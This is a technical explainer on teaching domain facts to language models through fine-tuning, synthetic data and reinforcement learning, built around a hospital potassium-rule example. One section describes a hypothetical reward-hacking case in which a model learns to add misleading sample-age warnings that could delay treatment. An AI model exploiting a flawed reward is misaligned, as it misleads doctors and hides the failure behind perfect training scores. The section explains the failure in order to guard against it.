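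*The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, still lists storage in feedforward layers and storage in attention as rival hypotheses. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained small models without feedforward layers. Removing these layers from a 20-layer model raised the average loss per token by 0.47. However, a 20-layer model with only attention came within about 0.006 of a standard 4-layer model with the same total number of weights, 24 million. Most of the remaining gap was on tokens that the model had to predict from its weights because the context helped little. On educational web text, where such tokens are common, the gap was 0.040. In the attention-only models, the attention output table took over the storage. Standard models therefore seem to keep most of their facts in feedforward layers, though attention seems able to hold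 facts too, at least in models this small.

The laboratory therefore can't look up or correct the potassium rule in any single place in a fine-tuned model. If the threshold changes to 6.3, the laboratory can update a retrieval system with one new page, but it would have to train a fine-tuned model further and run a new round of tests.

### Why one wording is not enough

If the laboratory trains its model repeatedly on the manual's sentence, the model learns to continue "A potassium result above" with "6.1". When a technician asks "Can I release a 6.4 from this morning?", the question produces different activations, and training on the manual's sentence may have had little effect on them.

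Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the models the question-and-answer format, but they could learn the facts about the people in the test only from the biographies.

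A follow-up, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), makes the main comparison, between single and varied biographies. When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, it answered more than 96.6% correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that bigger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not fix the failure with single biographies, even though the models had memorised the text.

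To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's activations at the person's name. With varied biographies, those activations held nearly all the information, but with a single biography per person, it was spread over the other words in the text. If the employer always comes after the same university and subject, the model can use that whole run of text as its cue, which is missing from a question that gives only the name. Shuffling the sentences makes the name the only reliable cue, so the model learns to attach the facts to it.

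Repetition therefore helps much more when the wording changes. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the series, counts each appearance of a fact in training as one exposure. Each person's biography has six sentences, which can come in any order, and each sentence has 50 possible templates. This allows about 11 trillion versions of one person's biography, so a thousand exposures can all use different text.

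Allen-Zhu and Li found two other ways to make facts easier to recall. One was to mix the questions about half of the people into the original training. Accuracy on the other half was then 86.6%, even with single biographies, and 77.7% when a language model had written the biographies in a more natural style. The other was to include varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, which also improved recall of others who had only one. A large pretrained model has already been trained on text about many subjects in many wordings, so it may need less variety for a new fact than these small models did.

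The models had at most a few hundred million weights and were trained on almost nothing but biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends the method by pointing out that none of the facts can be deduced from the others, so a right answer has to come from recall. It also cites evidence that small models trained on this data store and use facts much as large ones do.

### Articles, question-and-answer pairs and translations

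Three studies from 2025 varied the training data for already pretrained models. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran the largest, *From Style to Facts*, and began with two common uses of fine-tuning. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, using 500–700 sample exchanges for each tone. Another model then matched the answers to their tones with 96.3% accuracy. They also trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its pretraining data ended. It answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

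The two tests also differed in the format of the data, the amount to learn and the kind of question, so this may not be evidence that fine-tuning teaches style rather than facts. To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models on invented facts, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact, and gave each model six kinds of test. They kept only test questions that a model could answer five times out of five when the fact was in its prompt.

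Question-and-answer pairs were generally the best training format, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst. Models trained on the pairs outperformed models trained on articles even at filling in blanks in articles. Facts about a character the model was meant to play were not significantly easier to learn than facts about the outside world. So the gap between learning style and learning facts came largely from how people usually teach each one.

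Two of the findings suggest that the potassium rule would be hard to teach this way. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the value, answering 912 donors instead of 578, for example. A laboratory model that made this kind of mistake might give 6.5 instead of 6.1, which sounds reasonable but would let some bad results through. The models also had trouble using a fact as one step in longer reasoning, even when they could state it if asked directly. Training on worked reasoning helped with this but made the models worse at direct questions.

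*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) used less data. It trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 117 news articles published after the model's pretraining, with 1 to 40 rewritten versions of each, and tested it on 468 questions. Training on the articles alone raised accuracy a little. Adding paraphrases, all written with the same instruction, raised it more, and accuracy kept rising with the number of versions. Accuracy was highest when the versions were written with four different instructions, which asked for a simple version, an encyclopedic version, a dense version, and question-and-answer pairs. This was almost as accurate as giving the model the most relevant article in its prompt.

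The question-and-answer pairs probably made most of the difference, because the other three styles alone did about as well as plain paraphrases. Abonizio and colleagues instead credit the variety of instructions. Some of the pairs' advantage may be an artefact, because GPT-4o wrote the test questions and many of the training pairs, and the two sets may contain similar questions. Llama-2's own paraphrases worked as well as GPT-4o's, so a laboratory would not necessarily have to send its manual to an outside company to get useful training data.

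Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, used 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the American elections. They turned each fact into four exercises: a question to answer, a blank to fill, a French sentence to translate into English, and a sentence to convert into JSON, a structured data format. They trained five models on each type of exercise separately, then asked reworded direct questions and broader ones that required applying the fact. Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

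| Training exercise | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 53% | 24% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 15% |
| Convert to JSON | 20% | 16% |
| Translate | 16% | 12% |

Before training, most of the models scored 5–10% on the direct questions. Jan and colleagues attribute the differences between exercises to how much each one requires the model to understand the content. A simpler explanation may be that a training step changes the weights more when the right token starts with a low probability. In translation, the model can copy the name or number from the French input, so the right token starts with a high probability and training on it changes little. In a question-and-answer pair, the input lacks the fact, so the right token starts with a low probability. This would also explain why conversion to JSON worked poorly. The laboratory should therefore avoid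 training questions that quote the rule, since they would mainly teach the model to copy.

Accuracy on direct questions after question-and-answer training also rose with model size, from 38% for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to 72% for the one with 72 billion. But every model did worse on the broader questions. In *Memorizing is Not Enough*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore treat memorising a text, retrieving a fact from it, reasoning with the fact and associating it with others as separate levels of knowledge, and argue that each level needs its own training method.

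### Synthetic documents that connect facts

Few specialised subjects have thousands of varied descriptions of each fact, so developers have language models write them. The models can paraphrase existing pages, but a paraphrase contains only the connections that the original page makes. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of further paraphrases soon shrank, and proposed a method called EntiGraph to create more variety.

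In EntiGraph, a model first lists the important people, places, objects and concepts in a document. It then writes a new text about how two or three of them are related, with the source document in the prompt to discourage invention, and repeats this for many combinations. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. For the laboratory manual, one text might connect potassium with the age of a sample, and another might connect potassium, repeat tests and the dialysis ward. The second would include both the rule and its exemption, which is on page 212 of the manual, far from the rule.

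Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to expand 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text, then tested it on multiple-choice questions without access to the source documents. Each doubling of the synthetic data raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With all the data, training improved accuracy by 80% as much as giving the model the source documents during the test would have. Adding retrieval improved accuracy further, and retrieval worked better with the trained model than with the original one.

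The drawback is that EntiGraph uses a corpus 350 times the size of the original, written by a model that can make mistakes. An error such as "above 6.1 or older than four hours" could recur in hundreds of documents, and training would teach it as thoroughly as a correct statement. Varied documents also don't guarantee that a model can use a fact in reverse, since models often fail to infer "B is A" from "A is B". Even so, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recommends EntiGraph over repeated rephrasing, for the same reason that Yang's group gave in 2024.

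Another approach keeps the original text but tells the model where each passage fits in the subject. In *Structure-aware Domain Knowledge Injection for Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model build an outline of the subject, then trained Llama2-7B to predict each passage given its place in the outline. A passage in the manual might be placed under "chemistry, potassium, repeat tests". Ordinary continued pretraining followed by SFT gave 24.2% recall on closed-book questions. Adding the outline to the pretraining stage raised recall to 26.7%, and also adding it to the SFT answers raised it to 31.5%. The outline gives the model another cue for finding a passage, but its answers still missed more than two-thirds of the expected content.

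### How much LoRA can hold

Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once the data exceeds LoRA's capacity. How large does a body of knowledge have to be before this matters?

The invented biographies allow a rough estimate of how much information the weights must store. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and each of the four other independent attributes carries 7 to 10. That makes about 50 bits per person, or 5 million for all 100,000 people. A manual with 2,000 rules, each carrying about as much information as one biography, would hold only 100,000 bits. If each trained weight could store one bit, an assumption made purely for illustration, the three million weights of the rank-1 addition in the Thinking Machines experiments could hold the manual thirty times over but could not hold all the biographies.

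However, SFT and continued pretraining train the model to predict each document's incidental wording as well as its facts, and this can use up capacity. At one bit per token, the 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text would be too much even for a rank-128 addition to the same model, which would have about 384 million weights. The text probably carries less than one bit per token, because synthetic documents repeat themselves a lot. Still, a developer who expands a small manual into a huge corpus has more reason to consider full fine-tuning than the manual's size suggests.

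The rank of a weight change also limits how many facts it can store exactly. In the simplified picture behind ROME, one rank-1 change can set the output for one key exactly. A rank-16 addition to a single table can do this for 16 unrelated keys, and full fine-tuning can do it for as many keys as the table's width allows, which is thousands in a large model. Real models can store far more facts, because they have many tables and an answer only needs the highest score, not an exact output. But they have to pack the facts together, so the facts may interfere with each other.

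Experiments have not yet separated these effects. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, accuracy fell steadily, even though they increased the training data in proportion and trained for longer. All their models used LoRA, so the fall could come from its limited size or from interference that would also affect full fine-tuning. The biography experiments did include full fine-tuning, but it did not help with facts that the model had seen in only one wording. For a manual of a few thousand rules, the laboratory should probably work on varying the questions before it tries training every weight.

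## How reinforcement learning changes what the model says

For RL, the laboratory needs only a way to recognise the answers it wants, whereas for SFT it has to write them out. The expert's knowledge therefore starts outside the model, in an answer key, a program that tests the model's decision, or a rubric. It can affect the weights only through answers that the model produces.

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) describe the popular RL methods for language models as versions of one procedure. The developer draws questions, samples several answers to each from the model, has a person or program mark them as good or bad, and fine-tunes the model on the marked answers. Davis and Recht point out that no version of this procedure can make progress if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer.

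### Eight rollouts under GRPO

Suppose a model that has never been given the potassium rule gets a question about a result of 6.4 from a five-hour-old sample. It writes eight rollouts, seven with the answer "report" and one with the answer "repeat". The checking program gives the "repeat" rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0. The simplest form of RL treats each rollout as an SFT target and multiplies the resulting weight change by the reward. The seven wrong rollouts therefore have no effect, and the right one becomes more likely.

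In practice, developers usually compare each reward with what the model can be expected to earn on that question. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does this by training a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which needs no second model because it compares the rollouts with each other. The advantage of rollout i is

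A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the potassium example, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The right rollout has an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125/0.33 = −0.38. (The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives advantages of 2.47 and −0.35.) Training multiplies the update for every token in a rollout by that rollout's advantage, so "repeat" becomes more likely and "report" less likely.

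Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. One stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the model wrote the rollouts. The other is the usual KL penalty. With 64 rollouts per question, GRPO raised the accuracy of *DeepSeekMath*'s SFT model on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

If all eight rollouts say "report", every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight are right. When each rollout has a chance p of being right, the chance that the model learns nothing is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.1, for which this chance is 43%. At p = 0.01 it is 92%, so the model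 often learns nothing from the questions on which it most needs to improve.

Because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, the model can also pick up bad reasons. If the lucky rollout says "Repeat, because the limit is 6.0", training makes the wrong limit more likely along with the right decision. Over many rollouts this should correct itself, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right decision more often than unsound reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that, on this assumption and one other, the average advantage of a rollout with sound reasoning approaches

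(1 − c)(α − β) / s,

where c is the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α and β are the chances that sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Say that 10% of rollouts apply both conditions of the potassium rule and are always right, while the rest follow "high potassium means repeat" and are right 60% of the time. Sound reasoning then has an average advantage of 0.75, and unsound reasoning −0.08. But if every training question is about an old sample with a high result, both kinds of reasoning always succeed and the model learns nothing about the time limit. As with SFT, the training set needs cases where the right answer is to report at once.

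### Why rewards move unlikely answers slowly

A short derivation shows how differently SFT and RL treat an answer that the model rarely gives. Treat a complete answer as a single option with a score z, so that its probability is

p = e^z / (e^z + R),

where R is the sum of the same exponentials for all other answers. Raising z slightly raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. It raises log p by that amount divided by p, which is 1 − p. SFT maximises log p, so its push is 1 − p, as it was for a single token. Plain RL, with a reward of 1 for this answer and 0 for all others, maximises the average reward, which is p itself, so its push is p(1 − p). The extra factor of p is there because the model has to sample the answer before it can earn the reward, and it does so only a fraction p of the time.

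GRPO makes up for part of this. With many rollouts, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it leaves a push of √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht show that GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. With small groups the correction is weaker, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. The last column below applies their general formula to groups of eight:

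| Probability of the answer | SFT | Plain RL | GRPO, many rollouts | GRPO, eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0026 |

When an answer has a probability of 0.01, SFT pushes the model toward it a hundred times as strongly as plain RL does, and almost forty times as strongly as GRPO with eight rollouts.

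The comparison is a little unfair to RL, because many different answers can usually earn the reward. In RL, p is the combined probability of every answer the checking program accepts, while in SFT it is the probability of one exact wording. A model may say "repeat" in some form 10% of the time but have almost no chance of writing the laboratory's target answer word for word.

By the same algebra, SFT can be rewritten as a kind of RL. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) imagine that the model samples its own answers and receives a reward of 1/p whenever one exactly matches the target, where p is the probability the model gives that target. A target with a probability of 0.01 appears on average once in a hundred samples and receives a reward of 100, so the two factors cancel and the average update is the ordinary SFT update. Jiang and colleagues use this argument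 to treat SFT as a special case of RL.

Wu and colleagues argue that the 1/p factor makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare wordings. They remove it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after their version.

But that model already knew a great deal of mathematics. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried nearly the same change in subjects where models know less. In mathematics, where models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.8 before fine-tuning, removing the 1/p helped a lot. In medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.5, it made no clear difference. In puzzles built from a kind of lettering that the models had hardly seen, where the average was about 0.01, ordinary SFT did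 better.

The potassium threshold resembles the puzzles in that nothing in the model favours "6.1" over "6.5". The factor 1/p lets a few target answers overcome that. Wu and colleagues remove this factor to protect what a model already knows, but it is useful when the aim is to teach the model something new.

### Recall of facts after RL

The factor of p suggests that RL should work best on knowledge that a model already has but seldom expresses. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this so far. Yang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, on short, closed-book factual questions from four datasets. They told the models to answer with a single name or term and no reasoning. A larger model judged each answer right or wrong, and this judgement was the only reward. They removed every test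 question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models could not improve their test scores by memorising training answers.

They compared GRPO with three other kinds of training. SFT used the correct answers from the dataset. Rejection fine-tuning sampled five answers from the current model, fine-tuned it on a correct one, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained on pairs, each made up of the correct answer and the original model's most common wrong one. Averaged over the three models, the percentages of correct answers were:

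| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| RL (GRPO) | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

RL did much better than the other methods on two datasets and slightly better than SFT on PopQA. PPO and GRPO gave similar results. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, improved by 15 points on Natural Questions. The original models could not match these gains by taking the most common of 32 answers or by reasoning before they answered.

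Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to RL's combination of training on the model's own answers and making wrong answers less likely. Rejection fine-tuning does only the first of these, and DPO only the second. The explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, such as how many answers they learn from.

The gains from reinforcement learning do not seem to come only from learning what form of answer the datasets expect. SFT would have taught that too, and it hardly helped on Natural Questions. The gains also carried over from one dataset to another, except where SimpleQA was involved.

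The RL-trained models were more likely to answer a question correctly if the original model had already produced the right answer more often. For each test question that an original model got wrong, Yang and colleagues drew 128 random answers from that model and counted the correct ones. When none were correct, the RL-trained model answered the question correctly 6–13% of the time. This rose to about 52% when 9 to 16 were correct, and to about 84% when at least 65 were.

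Pass@k results were similar. The trained models' accuracy with one or two samples was often as high as the original models' accuracy with 16 or 32. With 256 samples each, the gap had nearly closed. RL had mostly taken right answers that the original models rarely gave and made them the most likely ones.

This also explains much of the failure on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately obscure questions. The original models got about 4% right, so most groups of rollouts earned no reward. The models may also have lacked many of the facts, in which case better recall could not have helped.

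More surprisingly, the hardest training questions helped most. For about 18% of the questions, the original model had given no correct answer in 128 tries. Training on these alone produced 83% of the gain from the full training set. Equally large sets produced 70% when the questions had 3 to 64 correct answers and 31% when they were easier. These shares add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate training run, and the model learns largely the same skill in each.

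A model can fail a question 128 times and still have some chance of answering it correctly. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of never appearing in 128 samples. Training used five rollouts per question on each of eight passes through the data, and those 40 rollouts give such an answer an 18% chance of appearing at least once. Among a thousand such questions, the model would receive some reward on about 180 even if it never improved, and each success makes the next one more likely. The SimpleQA result suggests that this learning starts only if there are enough successes elsewhere in the data.

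For a hospital laboratory, RL of this kind might bring out general knowledge about potassium that the model has but rarely uses, such as the effect of old samples. But the model has no knowledge of the laboratory's own rule, so it would have to guess. Suppose it guesses the correct threshold of 6.1 once in a hundred tries and the correct limit of four hours once in twenty. If the guesses are independent, it gets both right once in 2,000 rollouts. The model could in principle learn the rule through RL from these rare correct guesses, but a single SFT example contains the full rule.

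### Does RL add ability or sharpen it?

The result with 256 samples is relevant to a wider dispute that began with research on reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded in 2025 that original models could already produce the reasoning of RL-trained ones. They found that the RL-trained models did better when each model had only a few tries, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On this view, RL sharpens the model's distribution by concentrating probability on answers the model could already give, and the model loses some of its other answers in the process.

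Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 solutions to each of a set of competition mathematics problems, grouped those with similar text, and counted the groups. RL greatly reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, but it also removed some distinct right ones. This would explain why the original models catch up with the RL-trained ones when they have many tries. SFT on reasoning written by stronger models added new right solutions but left most of the wrong ones. Matsutani and colleagues think this difference is why developers often use SFT first and RL second. Their comparison used published models that different teams had trained on different data, so the methods alone may not explain the difference.

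Sharpening may come from the particular objective rather than from RL itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares objectives by the weight they give to a question that the model answers correctly with probability p. Plain RL gives every question a weight of 1, GRPO gives 1/√(p(1 − p)), and maximising log p would give 1/p. GRPO favours hard questions less than log p does, and it gives extra weight to very easy ones, where p is close to 1. The paper suggests that this extra weight on easy questions may contribute to the loss of rarer solutions.

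Its alternative, MaxRL, needs a change to one line of code. Where plain RL divides the sum of the successful rollouts' updates by the number of all rollouts, MaxRL divides it by the number of successful ones. With N rollouts, the weight on a question becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p,

which approaches 1/p as N grows. For p = 0.01 and 16 rollouts it is about 15. The paper trained two Qwen3 models on some 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. With many samples, GRPO fell below the original models, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. MaxRL improved on the original in seven of the eight combinations.

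Davis and Recht, however, see no general reason to prefer one of these objectives to another, since a sufficiently flexible model that maximized any of them would put all its probability on correct answers. In practice, training stops well short of the maximum, so each objective's weighting of the questions determines which ones the model improves on first.

The MaxRL results are good evidence against the strong claim that RL must narrow what a model can do, but weaker evidence that RL creates knowledge. A question still contributes nothing to training if no rollout succeeds, whatever its weight. In a maze test, the MaxRL researchers first gave the model a short period of supervised training to make sure it would sometimes find a way out.

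Both sides also rely on pass@k, which lucky guesses can inflate. With 256 tries at a problem with a short numerical answer, some right answers will come from wrong reasoning and make the original model look more able than it is. This matters less for factual recall, because an obscure name is hard to guess by luck. The evidence on recall favours sharpening, which may be all that a user needs, since a fact that the model gives once in thirty tries is of little use to someone who asks once.

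### Supplying the source text during sampling

One way to get past the limits of the model's own guesses is to show it the relevant text while it answers, then train it to answer without that text. *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this called reinforcement learning from augmented generation, or RLAG. The model answers each multiple-choice question twice, once with retrieved passages and once without, each time choosing the option to which it gives the highest probability. For the potassium question, it might choose "repeat" with the manual's page in the prompt and "report" without it.

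Training then minimises

log(1 + e^−(K + W − L − γ)).

K is the weighted log probability of the retrieved passages. W is the log probability of the option the model chose with the passages, measured with the passages in the prompt. L is the log probability of the option it chose without them, and γ is a fixed margin. Training therefore makes the manual's page more probable and "report" less probable. If the model chooses the same option with and without the passages, only K remains. After each update, the improved model chooses again.

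Nie and colleagues call these terms rewards, but the method has little in common with GRPO. K is close to continued pretraining on the passages, and W − L resembles a preference method such as DPO. The method assumes that the choice made with the passages is the better one, and doesn't check it against an answer key. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that W and L guide the training but don't themselves put knowledge into the model. The model therefore learns the rule mostly through K, which trains it on text from outside the model.

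They tested the trained models without the passages. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Medicine | Law | Astronomy | Current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 39.3 | 46.7 | 30.2 |
| Continued pretraining | 29.2 | 35.0 | 48.7 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 32.2 | 37.6 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT | 33.3 | 36.8 | 48.0 | 35.8 |
| RLAG | 34.8 | 41.9 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

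RLAG's gain was largest on current events, where it beat the best alternative by 19 points for this model and by 14 and 10 points for the two other models in the study. On the law test, it answered only three more of the 117 questions correctly than the untrained model did. SFT did slightly better than RLAG in two of the smaller comparisons with other models.

The current-events material was also unusually easy to cover. It was about 51,500 tokens long, compared with 17.3 million for the medical textbooks, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test questions from the same short passages. A laboratory with a 20-page guide might hope for a similar gain, but one with a shelf of textbooks should expect less. All the scores come from ranking options that the test supplied, so a model that ranks "6.1" above four other numbers may still fail to produce it without being given options.

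### Rubrics and partial credit

Another approach keeps the model's own rollouts but grades them more finely. A rubric could give separate credit for naming the threshold and for naming the time limit. If the model guesses the threshold once in 100 tries and the time limit once in 20, it would then earn some reward about once in 17 rollouts, instead of once in 2,000, and could learn the two parts separately. Some developers compute partial credit from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

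Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, had little expert time available for training a model to rewrite questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. From the explanations, the team derived four criteria with fixed weights: keeping the question's intent (0.35), keeping its names and other key items (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). Another model, which did not change during training, gave each query 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. The final reward combined this score with a measure of how well the search worked.

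Before training, the team checked how many groups of eight rollouts would contain any difference in reward. The share was 6.5% with a simple hit-or-miss reward, 41% with a graded reward based only on search results, and about 44% with a combined reward that added a rubric to the graded one. After training with the graded reward alone, the model's rewritten questions did no better than the originals. Both put a passage with the answer among the top three search results for 71.9% of questions. Adding the rubric raised the model's figure to 74.0%, while training with the hit-or-miss reward gave 68.0%, which was worse than using the original questions.

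So the expert criteria added about two points. This result provides little evidence of how well a rubric conveys specialised knowledge, because the test used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones and the criteria describe what makes a good query in any field.

GRPO can also exaggerate small differences in rubric scores, because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four comments to a doctor score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 give the same advantages. When the comments are about equally good, training can therefore follow the grader's random errors.

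### How training exploits a flawed rubric

Suppose a biochemist at the laboratory writes a rubric for comments on high potassium results. It gives a quarter of the marks each for mentioning the sample's age, warning that the result may be falsely high, suggesting a new sample, and being polite. The biochemist had old samples in mind, but the training questions also include fresh ones.

For a potassium of 6.4 from a one-hour-old sample, a good comment would tell the doctor to take the result seriously. Seven of eight rollouts do this politely and score 0.25. In the eighth, the model writes that the result may be falsely high because of the sample's age and suggests drawing another, which scores 1. The advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38, so training makes the misleading comment more likely. After enough steps, the model may attach the same warning to every result. The training log then shows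 a perfect score of 1 for every rollout, while doctors learn to ignore the warnings or, worse, delay treatment for a patient whose potassium really is high.

The model can learn to exploit a rubric without intending to cheat, because it samples many answers and GRPO reinforces whichever score best, including ones that the rubric's author did not foresee. A grader without access to the laboratory's records may also give credit for "the sample was nine hours old" when the true figure was five, so the reward doesn't favor copying the age correctly. A right-or-wrong reward similarly fails to discourage guessing, since a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting ignorance.

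A reward can also be too strict. When Yang and colleagues replaced their judge with a program that accepted only exact matches, Llama scored 32.1% on Natural Questions after RL, compared with 46.4% using the original judge and 30.2% before training. The program had given no reward for correct answers that were worded differently. They also compared the original judge with people on 200 answers from before and after RL. The judge sometimes rejected answers that people accepted, but it never accepted one that people rejected, so the gains are unlikely to have come from the model exploiting the judge.

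As precautions, Bansal and colleagues checked that the rubric ranked good queries above poor ones before they used it, penalised conversational padding and run-together words, and applied a KL penalty. After training, two other models that had not been given the rubric graded answers based on the search results. The average score they gave rose from 0.743 to 0.755 when the rubric was part of the reward. The rise is small, but it suggests that the model had learned more than how to get high scores from its grader.

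Checking a rubric before training covers only the kinds of answer the model gives at that point. The misleading potassium comment might not appear in a sample of 100 answers from the untrained model, but RL is designed to make rare, high-scoring answers common. The laboratory should therefore have its biochemists grade new rollouts at intervals during training, without seeing the rubric scores. It should stop training if the rubric scores keep rising but the biochemists' grades do not.

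## What the model infers from new information and whether it treats it as true

A laboratory manual implies many facts that it doesn't state. If one page says that form K-17 records repeat potassium tests, it follows that the form to use for a repeat potassium test is K-17. Page 212 exempts samples from the dialysis ward, and if another page lists the fourth-floor clinic as part of that ward, the clinic's samples are exempt too. Whether a model draws such conclusions depends partly on whether the manual is in its prompt or its weights.

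### Why a model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer from B

Suppose the laboratory trains its model on the sentence "Form K-17 records repeat potassium tests". The model can then complete "Form K-17 records", but when a technician asks which form records repeat potassium tests, it may name almost any form. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it in terms of a fact relating A to B and the correct inverse fact relating B to A. Sometimes the relation must change when the names are swapped, as when "A is more dangerous than B" becomes "B is less dangerous than A".

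The cause lies in which tokens the model has to predict during training. It predicts "repeat potassium tests" with "Form K-17" in its context, so training raises p(B | A). It predicts "K-17" with only the word "Form" before it, so it gets no practice at predicting A from B. In principle the forward probabilities contain the reverse answer, by Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / Σ p(B | A′) p(A′),

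where the sum runs over every form A′. Say there are 50 equally common forms, and the model gives B a probability of 0.9 after K-17 and 0.002 after each of the others. The formula then gives K-17 a probability of about 0.90. But the model doesn't carry out this sum when the technician asks.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation. They trained Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, on texts that gave each fact first with a part hidden and then in full, so that the model sometimes had to predict A when B had already appeared. The model then answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When they hid other parts of the sentence but never A, accuracy was zero.

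Even the successful training did not seem to give the model a single, two-way record of each fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier given the step from one fact to another could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, though their classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

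The remedy therefore lies mostly in the training data. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models do understand inverse relations, and training on facts in both orders makes forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a new training data recipe to raise a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversals from near zero to 50%.

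The technician's question is much easier to answer when the sentence is in the prompt, because attention can link the words "repeat potassium tests" to the form's name just before them.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either by fine-tuning it on a set of documents or by putting the whole set in its prompt. In both cases they compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers. The two conditions did not match exactly for the largest datasets, where they put only one document in eight in the prompt because the documents repeated many of the facts and longer contexts confused the model.

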